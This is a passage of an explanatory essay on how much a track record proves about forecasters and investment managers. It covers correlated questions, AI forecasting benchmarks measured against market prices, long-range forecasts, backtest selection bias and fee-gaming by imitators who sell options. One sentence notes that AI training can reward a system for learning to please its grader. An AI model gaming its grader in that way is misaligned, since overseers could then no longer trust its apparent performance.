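| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5 |

A correlation of 0.05 is far too small to notice between any two questions, yet it makes 1,000 questions worth only about 20 independent ones. However many questions the forecaster answers, they can never be worth more than 1 ÷ r independent ones, because extra questions cannot average out luck that affects all of them. Ding and Martin found the same kind of limit for investors, with the same cause.

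The formula can make the problem look worse than it usually is, because most questions in a varied contest are barely related. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into 100 unrelated groups of ten, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Each group then counts as 1.8 independent questions, and the whole record counts as about 180. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.0045, which gives the same 180 in the formula. A thousand questions about one election or one financial crisis would count as far fewer.

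Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of the luck they share. If an unexpected war hurts both scores, most of the damage cancels when one is subtracted from the other, much as subtracting the market's return removes noise from a fund's record. But the cancellation is incomplete if the forecasters took different views of the war. If that left a correlation of just 0.01 between the score differences on different questions, the 99 questions of spring 2026 would be equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the confidence interval would run from about −6.3 to 3.8. Establishing a gap of 1.25 points takes about 850 independent questions, but no number of questions of the same kind would be equivalent to more than 100. Metaculus would have to ask about other subjects or wait for other years.

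For its first contest, Metaculus reduced the problem by giving related questions less weight. Each question in a group of N logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1). Three such questions count as 1.5 in total, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Metaculus admits that judging how closely questions are related is often subjective. The weights made a large difference to the rankings. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted for less. Another fell from 18th to 36th despite having answered more than 100 questions.

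### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares many more AI systems on many more questions. Tetlock is the institute's president. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

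In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. These often require judgment about unusual events, while AI systems have a natural advantage on questions that mostly require looking up data.

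Harford gives scores from that autumn on an index where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50. The superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to events that all happened would score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

The institute warns that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions from the newer AI systems, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable over time. It also warns that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. The test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy and also, as in the Metaculus contests, with a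 modest gap in either direction.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, raised two objections in *Not So Fast*. First, some of the market questions require little judgment, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely work out from climate data. Second, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that mostly copies the market would score well without much skill of its own.

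*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters added to the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few of 527 unskilled entries would pass an ordinary test by luck.

This comparison is slightly too strict because the forecasters saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while Dominus's main test used the more accurate price from the due date. But Dominus also calculated the score for repeating the older price, and 75% of the entries on the leaderboard did no better. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the price, hardly better than always saying 50%. They scored 68.1 when they were given it, but would have scored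 70.9 by copying it.

Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came closest to beating the market. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so these results deserve more weight than two surprises picked from a list of 527. Yet the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, rests on only 57 resolved market questions. The evidence favors real skill beyond the market price, but a few questions could still change that conclusion.

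The market price is a benchmark for forecasters, as an index fund is for investors. Anyone can look it up for free, so a user should judge an advisor by how much its forecasts improve on that price. Fewer than a hundred questions can be enough to show that a forecaster beats guessing, but showing that one beats a good market takes many more because the remaining advantage is small. On questions that no market covers, a user has to use a weaker benchmark, such as how often similar events have happened.

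ForecastBench also shows that a published score can change even when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts two years earlier. The questions in the pool had become harder on average, and the formula for the index rescaled everyone's results. The superforecasters' difference from the market price did not change, and Dominus recommends quoting that instead.

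### What a year of forecasts supports

A year of varied questions can show that someone does much better than guessing, and often better than most other forecasters, on questions like those in the record. The questions in the spring 2026 contest, which all resolved between January and May, included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A good score on them is strong evidence of skill at forecasting events a few months away, but it does not directly measure accuracy over decades or the ability to make money by trading.

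Even over a few months, people often need a different kind of forecast from the ones in these contests. Someone choosing between two plans wants to know what would happen under each. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

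A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a decision-maker. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. This could be accurate simply because voters turn against the Republicans when the economy is already bad, in which case it isn't evidence of how the Democrats would affect the economy. Nobody can rerun the election with a different winner to check their effect. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. A good record there would show some ability to predict the effects of decisions, though in a much simpler world.

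Forecasters have been less successful at predicting AI progress, even on ordinary questions with short deadlines. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. If forecasters are too cautious about AI progress in general, the same mistake will affect their answers to hundreds of questions about it. Those questions would then provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones, and a good record on elections and car sales would not reveal the problem.

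## Whether accuracy over months carries over to decades

A forecaster can build a record within a year only on questions that resolve quickly. That record helps with a thirty-year question only if both kinds of question require the same skill. Suppose someone has answered enough short-term questions to establish beyond doubt that their skill at them is two standard deviations above average. If skill at short-term questions and skill at long-term ones have a correlation of 0.8, this person is almost certain to be better than average at long-term questions. With a correlation of 0.3 the chance is about 74%, and with 0.1 it is about 58%. Answering more short-term questions would not raise any of these figures, because the uncertainty is now about the correlation, which nobody has measured well.

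### General habits and long-run change

The main reason to expect a high correlation between accuracy over months and accuracy over decades is that good forecasters seem to rely on general habits. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's best forecasters were more open-minded than the rest, benefited from training in probability, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. A forecaster can start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust for what is different this time, whether the forecast is for next month or for 2060.

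Some of these habits matter more over long periods. If an event has a chance f of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, then

chance within T years = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly chances would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%.

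The formula assumes that f stays the same, which is often reasonable over a few months but doubtful over decades. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a flood this winter from past winters. The chance of a flood in 2060 also depends on how fast the sea rises and how the river changes, and a good record on winter floods is little evidence that the forecaster can predict either. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, likewise argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

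Forecasts over short periods can reveal little of what a forecaster knows about the long run. For example, suppose shares beat cash by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a yearly standard deviation of 20%. One forecaster knows this, and another believes shares have no advantage. Both must say how likely shares are to beat cash.

| Period | Informed forecast | Mistaken forecast | Average cost of the mistake (Brier score) |
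|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 53% | 50% | 0.0008 |
| Thirty years | 91% | 50% | 0.17 |

The loss from the mistake is about 200 times as large over thirty years. Yet the difference between the two forecasters' scores would reach an expected t-statistic of 2 only after about 4,800 monthly questions, which would take 400 years. One of them would give terrible advice about a pension, but they would look equally skilled in a contest with monthly deadlines.

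Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, respond to the objection that long-range accuracy quickly falls to chance by arguing that forecasters who see only a few years ahead can still be valuable if they update quickly and governments adjust their policies in small steps. This is a good answer for decisions that people can revise, but it is less helpful to a city that has to choose the height of a flood barrier before building it.

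### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect short-run accuracy with long-run judgment began in June 2022. Over the next four months, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants also tried to persuade one another. Some of the 172 questions had deadlines within three years, while others covered risks up to 2100.

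By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

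Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This gave weak evidence that the group could beat the no-change rule, but the group did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Some of the participants' lead over the public may therefore have come from knowing how little usually changes in three years, which is less useful for forecasting thirty years ahead.

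The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Short-run skill may still be useful over decades despite this result, because the researchers compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are right. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%, poor forecasters give anything from 0.1% to 40%, and good ones stay between 2% and 10%. The good forecasters are much closer to that estimate, but if the two groups have the same average, accuracy will not correlate with the size of the estimate.

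The 38 questions also measure skill poorly. In the Good Judgment Project, which had roughly 125 questions a year, forecasters' scores in one year had a correlation of about 0.65 with their scores in the next. If those questions were typical, scores from two sets of 38 questions would have a correlation of only about 0.36. Suppose true short-run skill had a correlation of 0.2 with some belief about 2100. Noise in the scores would reduce this to 0.2 × √0.36 = 0.12. With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so the researchers would probably have missed it. Several of the 38 questions concerned AI progress, so forecasters who were lucky on one tended to be lucky on the others, which made the correlation even easier to miss.

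The result does show that short-run scores cannot yet settle the participants' large disagreements. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two sides agree about the next three years, what happens in those years cannot show which side is right about the century.

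A short-term question is more useful if the two sides disagree about the answer. Suppose one side gives some AI milestone a 60% chance by 2030 and the other gives it 20%. If the milestone arrives, an observer who thought both sides equally likely to be right should now give the first side a 75% chance of being right. If both sides had given the milestone 40%, the observer would have learned nothing about which side is right. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people to look for questions of this kind that would resolve by 2030 and change their views the most. The worried group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. A record on these questions would be better evidence of long-run judgment than a longer record on elections and car sales, but it will not exist for several years.

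The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. The institute will then be able to compare the same people's accuracy over three years and over eight. That will directly test whether accuracy carries over to a longer period, though eight years is still far short of decades.

### Why old long-range forecasts are little help

Researchers could avoid the wait by scoring forecasts that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has to make long-range forecasts of its own. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he concluded that it is difficult to learn much from those old forecasts.

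Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but a scorer still has to decide how close is close enough, since the forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Those probabilities matter because someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%.

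The old exercises also lack a benchmark. A forecaster can be right every time by predicting only what is obvious, and few of the exercises recorded what an ordinary educated person would have predicted or what extrapolating a simple trend would have given. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organizers of even the best-known studies had ever checked the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. He commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, but its findings were hard to interpret for some of the same reasons.

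Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems. But most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts covered only one to six months. Tetlock's earlier study of experts included longer-range questions, but most of the 25-year ones had not yet resolved when Muehlhauser wrote.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts in world politics

Those questions resolved in 2022. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues compared experts on each subject with well-educated generalists, and both with a rule that predicts no change. These are their average Brier scores:

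| Years ahead | Nuclear: no-change rule | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: experts | Borders: no-change rule | Borders: generalists | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts put the average chance of going nuclear at 72% for countries that did and 9% for countries that did not. The generalists put it at 52% and 13%. The experts spent only about a minute on each country. On questions about borders, expertise made no difference, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

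This is the best evidence that some people can forecast decades ahead, and it gives some support to the idea that accuracy over shorter periods carries over to longer ones. The group that was more accurate over five years was also more accurate over 25, and its accuracy declined more slowly. But part of that link is automatic because the questions were cumulative, so a country that tested a bomb within five years had also tested one within 25. Anyone who in 1997 expected Pakistan to test a bomb within five years, as it did in 1998, received credit at all three horizons.

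The number of independent results is also much smaller than it seems. Tetlock and colleagues report a t-statistic of 4.5 for the nuclear experts' lead, but they treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate results. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Pakistan conducted its tests in response to India's. The evidence is closer to two or three successes, plus a long list of countries, such as Sweden and Brazil, that both experts and generalists thought unlikely to build a bomb.

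Skeptics of long-range forecasting therefore object that the questions were too easy. The researchers partly agree, since they deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to find out whether long-range skill exists anywhere. But they reply that the experts were still ahead when only the three actual cases were counted as hard, and when Iran, which came close to building a weapon, was added. This makes it less likely that the experts led only because they dismissed obvious non-candidates more firmly, but the evidence still rests on a few cases.

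Rare disasters are a further problem because history happens only once. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance to the use of nuclear weapons in war within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No such war happened, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. We can't tell from one outcome whether the true risk was 1% or 20%. Trusting the experts more would also barely change the forecast for the end of this century, since their average estimate for the next hundred years was 40% and the others' was 42%.

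### Forecasts of AI progress

Skill may also fail to carry over from one subject to another, even when the deadline is close. AI progress is a useful test because superforecasters had excellent records on politics and economics before they began forecasting it. The tournament in 2022 included four questions about what AI systems would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what then happened:

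| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were closer each time, but this doesn't show that they understood technology better in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts did in both subjects, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI.

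The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem that Alexander reported was another underestimate. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI solved one of these problems in September 2026 by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. AI researchers also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median estimate for the date of such a result was about 2054.

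A single miss on a 5% forecast proves little, since one in twenty such events should happen. But the errors mostly went in one direction, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Todd adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd, whose own forecasts also mostly underestimated the pace of progress, explains that progress sped up in 2024 and that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one, but the new trend continued. Pulling a recent result toward the long-run average, as the shrinkage formula does with a fund manager's record, is normally a good habit, but it fails when the average itself has changed. A forecaster who learned the habit from hundreds of stable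 questions may apply it too confidently to an unstable one.

Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI system scored 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth so far. Forecasters erred mostly on what AI systems can do and how much revenue they bring in, so a forecaster's record on AI's effects on the economy may be a poor guide to their judgment of AI itself. Some experts told Alexander that they saw no special problem with forecasting AI.

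For thirty-year questions, forecasting AI may not remain separate from forecasting other subjects. If AI eventually has a large effect on growth, work or medicine, forecasters who misjudge its progress will also misjudge pensions and public spending, even if they forecast those subjects well while the effect was small.

### Conditional questions

Long-range advice usually also requires conditional forecasts, such as how much damage floods will do to a city by 2060 with and without a new barrier. Alexander attributes AI systems' weak results in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test to something like a failure to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander consulted expect the systems' conditional forecasts to improve gradually, not jump suddenly to the level of ordinary forecasts. The institute is preparing a test that should give a better measure within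 a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

Records on conditional questions grow slowly because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If an advisor forecasts the result of both options in 100 decisions, only 100 of the 200 forecasts can ever be scored. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund bets on the option that nobody chose.

Scoring the forecast for the chosen option does not show whether the advisor understood the decision's effect, which is the difference between the forecasts for the two options. An advisor who is 10 points too optimistic about both options still gets the difference right, while one who is accurate about the chosen option may be badly wrong about the other. Alexander describes a way to improve the forecasts, in which an AI system makes a separate forecast for every combination of the other factors that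 matter, then compares cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but only moderately expensive for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but no study has yet measured how well it works. For the flood barrier, the city could score only one of the two forecasts, and not until 2060.

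## How selection and hidden risk flatter a record

A long record can still mislead if it isn't a fair sample of what a manager or forecaster can do. A seller may have picked it out of many because it looked good, or the manager may have earned it by risking a large loss that hasn't happened yet. In either case, the record can pass an ordinary significance test even if the manager or forecaster has no skill.

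### The best of many unskilled records

Suppose a researcher tries many trading strategies, and each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, meaning that it earns no more than cash in the long run. Over a record of T years, luck gives the observed yearly ratios a standard deviation of about 1/√T. Some will be well above zero, and the researcher will naturally present the highest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how high the best of N independent ratios will be on average:

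expected best ratio ≈ [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))] / √T

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of results below it. With 45 strategies, the two points are z(0.978) = 2.01 and z(0.992) = 2.40, and the bracketed expression equals 2.24. Dividing by √5 for five years of data gives a best ratio of 1.00, even though every true ratio is zero.

| Strategies tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best ratio, 5 years of data | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
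|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 24 |

Trying 45 unskilled strategies on five years of data gives about a 44% chance of finding at least one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 or more, compared with 1.3% for a single unskilled strategy. Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1. That is too strong, because 1 is the average ratio for the best of 45 strategies.

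Bailey and colleagues also generated about four years of random daily prices, on which no trading rule could have any skill. They tried 8,800 rules that differed in the day of the month to trade, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule, which bought on the eleventh business day and held for four days, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and an ordinary test of that rule alone gave a p-value below 1%. If all 8,800 rules had been independent, the best ratio would have averaged about 1.9. But many were nearly the same, and 1.27 is what the best of about 100 independent rules would reach.

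A strategy chosen this way has no advantage afterwards. In one set of simulations, the winner's ratio averaged about 1.7 in the half of the data used to choose it and about zero in the other half. Bailey and colleagues add that if gains tend to reverse, the winner's later ratio can be negative, and conclude that a good backtest can predict losses. That depends on the market. The shares in Carhart's study tended to keep rising for a while after a good year, which would favor the winner.

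Predictions made in advance can also mislead if the audience sees only some of them. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud in which someone emails a market forecast to a large list each month, predicting a rise to half the recipients and a fall to the rest, then drops everyone who received the wrong forecast. If the list starts with 10,240 people, ten will have seen ten correct forecasts in a row after ten months.

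### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a reported ratio both for the number of strategies tried and for lopsided or fat-tailed returns. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the strategies tried, N, and calculate V, the variance of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Multiply √V by the bracket in the formula above. The result, SR₀, is the best ratio that luck alone would produce on average.
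3. Calculate how many standard errors the chosen strategy's ratio, SR, lies above that threshold: (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + ((γ₄ − 1) / 4) × SR²). Here n is the number of returns, γ₃ and γ₄ are their skewness and kurtosis, and all ratios are per period.
4. Find the share of a normal curve below that number of standard errors. This share is the deflated Sharpe ratio, and 95% is the usual bar.

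Suppose a seller offers a strategy with a yearly ratio of 1.5 over five years of monthly returns. The returns are normal, and the ratios of all the strategies tried vary as much as luck alone would make them. The evidence then depends on how many strategies the seller tried:

| Strategies tried | Threshold, as a yearly ratio | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Chance that the best of that many unskilled strategies reaches 1.5 |
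|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 45 | 1.00 | 86% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% | 33% |

With 45 strategies, the deflated ratio falls below the 95% threshold even though luck would rarely produce such a good result. To pass, the seller must show that the strategy's true ratio is above 1.00, which is harder than showing it is above zero. With 1,000 strategies, luck is enough to explain the result.

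Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, use something closer to the last column. If one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one. They calculate the chance that luck alone would produce a ratio at least as high as the reported one in any of the tests, then find the lower ratio that would be as likely to arise by luck in a single test. If a strategy chosen from 200 has a ratio of 0.75 over twenty years, the corrected ratio is 0.32.

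Investors often halve a backtest's Sharpe ratio, which Harvey and Liu call a serious mistake. By their method, a ratio of 1.0 over twenty years would fall only to about 0.7, while a ratio of 0.5 would fall almost to zero. Halving is therefore too harsh on the stronger result and too generous to the weaker one.

### The missing number

Both corrections require the number of strategies tried, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. A buyer who sees only one backtest also can't apply the false discovery method used for mutual funds, because it requires the full set of results.

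Even honest researchers can find it hard to count their trials. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) reports eight rows of results, but its plan allowed for 2,916 combinations of settings and five random starting points, or 14,580 possible runs. The paper uses 14,580 and warns that using eight would understate selection bias by three orders of magnitude. The count would be off by that much, but the threshold rises only from about 1.5 standard deviations to about 4, so a rough count is far better than none.

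The number of strategies that beat a threshold is harder to interpret when the strategies are similar. *VST* (2026) reports on the best 20 of 852 portfolios that AI agents found. 47 of the 852 beat the threshold for independent trials, when only about one should have if all were independent and unskilled. But the portfolios were correlated, so the same luck could have lifted many of them together. The correlation also made the threshold too high, because the effective number of trials was below 852.

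Software can keep count of the strategies tried. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes its number of trials from a log of every strategy that an AI-driven search evaluated, rather than from the researchers' memory. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, kept such a log for strategies based on AI readings of company news. They also locked away the results for January to July 2026 until they had fixed their plan, and took separate precautions against look-ahead. In exploratory work, some trading conditions chosen on 2025 data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 but failed on the 2026 data.

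Data locked away for a final test give a fair result only if researchers use them once. If someone tries 45 strategies on them and reports the best, selection inflates that result just as it would on the original data.

A buyer who can't learn the number of trials can calculate how many would make the record unremarkable. For the ratio of 1.5 over five years, it takes about 1,400. That many hidden attempts are easy to believe if the seller searched old data with a computer, but implausible if the seller wrote the strategy down before the five years began. Other people's attempts count too if the seller borrowed an idea because it had worked in published data. Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 factors that researchers had tested as explanations of share returns, and suspect that thousands more went unreported.

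### Imitating a skilled manager

A manager who has tried only one strategy can also have a misleading record. Suppose a strategy has a 10% chance each year of losing everything. To match the benchmark on average, it has to beat the benchmark by 11.1% in each year that it avoids the loss, since 0.9 × 1.111 = 1. Its chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If 1,000 managers use such a strategy, after five years about 590 will be 69% ahead of the benchmark without having had a bad year.

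These managers look highly skilled on ordinary tests because their lead hardly varies, which makes their information ratios very high. The correction for skewness doesn't help, because an analyst can calculate skewness only from losses that have already happened. Even a client who understood the danger would learn little from five good years. If the client at first thought the manager was equally likely to be using this strategy or a safe one with the same steady gains, those five years would lower the chance of the dangerous strategy only from 50% to 37%.

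Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any series of returns above the benchmark in this way, without knowing how a skilled manager earned them. To beat cash by 10% in a year, a manager with a $100 million fund could do the following:

1. Put the $100 million in a safe asset.
2. Find an option that pays its buyer $1 if a share index is below a certain level on a certain date, and choose the level so that the option sells for 9.1 cents.
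3. Sell 110 million of these options. The sale brings in $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay the buyers if they win.
4. If the index stays above the level, keep the $110 million. If it falls below, pay out everything.

Because shares tend to earn more than cash, the chance of a payout is no higher than the option's price implies. The manager therefore has at least a 1 ÷ 1.10 = 90.9% chance of succeeding each year, and at least a 38.6% chance of succeeding ten years in a row. In general, the chance of multiplying a fund by x relative to its benchmark is at least 1/x.

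The imitation pays well. Suppose the safe asset earns 5% a year and the manager charges 2% of the fund plus 20% of the gains above that rate. Foster and Young calculate that the imitator can expect to collect a little over $40 million in fees over ten years, while a manager who could really earn the extra 10% would collect over $80 million. They add that a manager who sincerely believes in a dangerous strategy produces the same record, so intent makes no difference to the client. Training an AI system can also reward hidden faults without anyone intending it, if the system learns to please its grader.

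The proof shows what is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. Foster and Young cite research in which the returns of many share-focused hedge funds resembled those from selling such options. That resemblance doesn't show that the managers meant to deceive anyone.

### Why changing the fees does not help

Imitators can still profit under stricter contracts. Many hedge funds pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, but an imitator's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. If the bonus is delayed for ten years, the fund will probably collapse first, but it will be so large if it survives that the expected bonus is still about $43 million. Requiring managers to invest their own money reduces the profit from imitation but doesn't remove it, because their stake still earns the benchmark return on average and they also collect fees.

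A penalty for losses can't deter imitators without also deterring skilled managers. Suppose a manager must deposit $10, which the client keeps if the fund collapses within a year. An imitator who aims to beat the benchmark by 10% has a 1/11 chance of losing the deposit and a 10/11 chance of earning the fee, so imitation is profitable on average if the fee is above $1. But a skilled manager who can actually beat the benchmark by 10% could have earned an extra $1 by investing the $10 privately, and so also wants a fee above $1. A larger deposit raises the minimum fee equally for both.

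A later version of the work, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by returns alone. The argument assumes that imitators care only about average earnings. Many real managers would hate to see their fund collapse, which should discourage some of them. Foster and Young reply that an imitator can spread this risk by starting several funds.

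### The twentyfold test

*A Martingale Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2008) proposed a test that works whatever the pattern of returns. It divides the value of $1 invested in the fund by the value of $1 invested in the benchmark at the same time. This relative wealth starts at 1 and can't fall below zero. If the manager has no skill, its expected value never rises above 1.

The chance that relative wealth reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. A 6% chance of having 20 would contribute 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 to the average, and no outcome could be negative to bring the average back down to 1. The same limit applies to the chance of *ever* reaching 20. If a client moves into the benchmark as soon as relative wealth reaches 20, expected relative wealth is still no more than 1, so the chance of getting there is at most 5%.

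The strategy with a 10% yearly chance of collapse can't beat this limit. It would need about 28 years to reach 20, and its chance of surviving that long is about 5%. Skilled managers need a long time too:

| Lead over the benchmark each year | Years to grow twentyfold relative to it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 151 |
| 4% | 76 |
| 10% | 31 |
| 20% | 16 |

If the manager's yearly lead averages 4% with a standard deviation of 8%, the information ratio is 0.5 and an ordinary test would need only 16 years of results. A test that assumes nothing about losses that haven't happened needs another 60 years.

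The benchmark must carry the same market risk as the fund, or a manager could beat it by borrowing to buy the index. An analyst might remove market risk with a regression like Jensen's, but then testing the fund's highest value can mislead. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, give the example of a fund that held twice its value in the US market from 1926 to mid-1968 and then bet twice its value against the market until 2010. Its average exposure over the whole period was about zero, so the regression would remove nothing, and its value had grown 226-fold by 1968. An analyst who used that peak would find skill where there was none. Foster, Stine and Young therefore apply the test only to the value at the end of a fixed period.

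They tried this version on Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, and on an imaginary Piggyback fund, which holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by selling options that will eventually bankrupt it:

| | t-statistic | Growth after removing cash and market returns | Largest chance of this without skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway, 1976–2010 | 3.9 | 79-fold | 1.3% |
| Piggyback fund | 17 | about 7-fold | 14% |

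The ordinary test ranks the fraud far above Berkshire, while the stricter one puts them in the right order.

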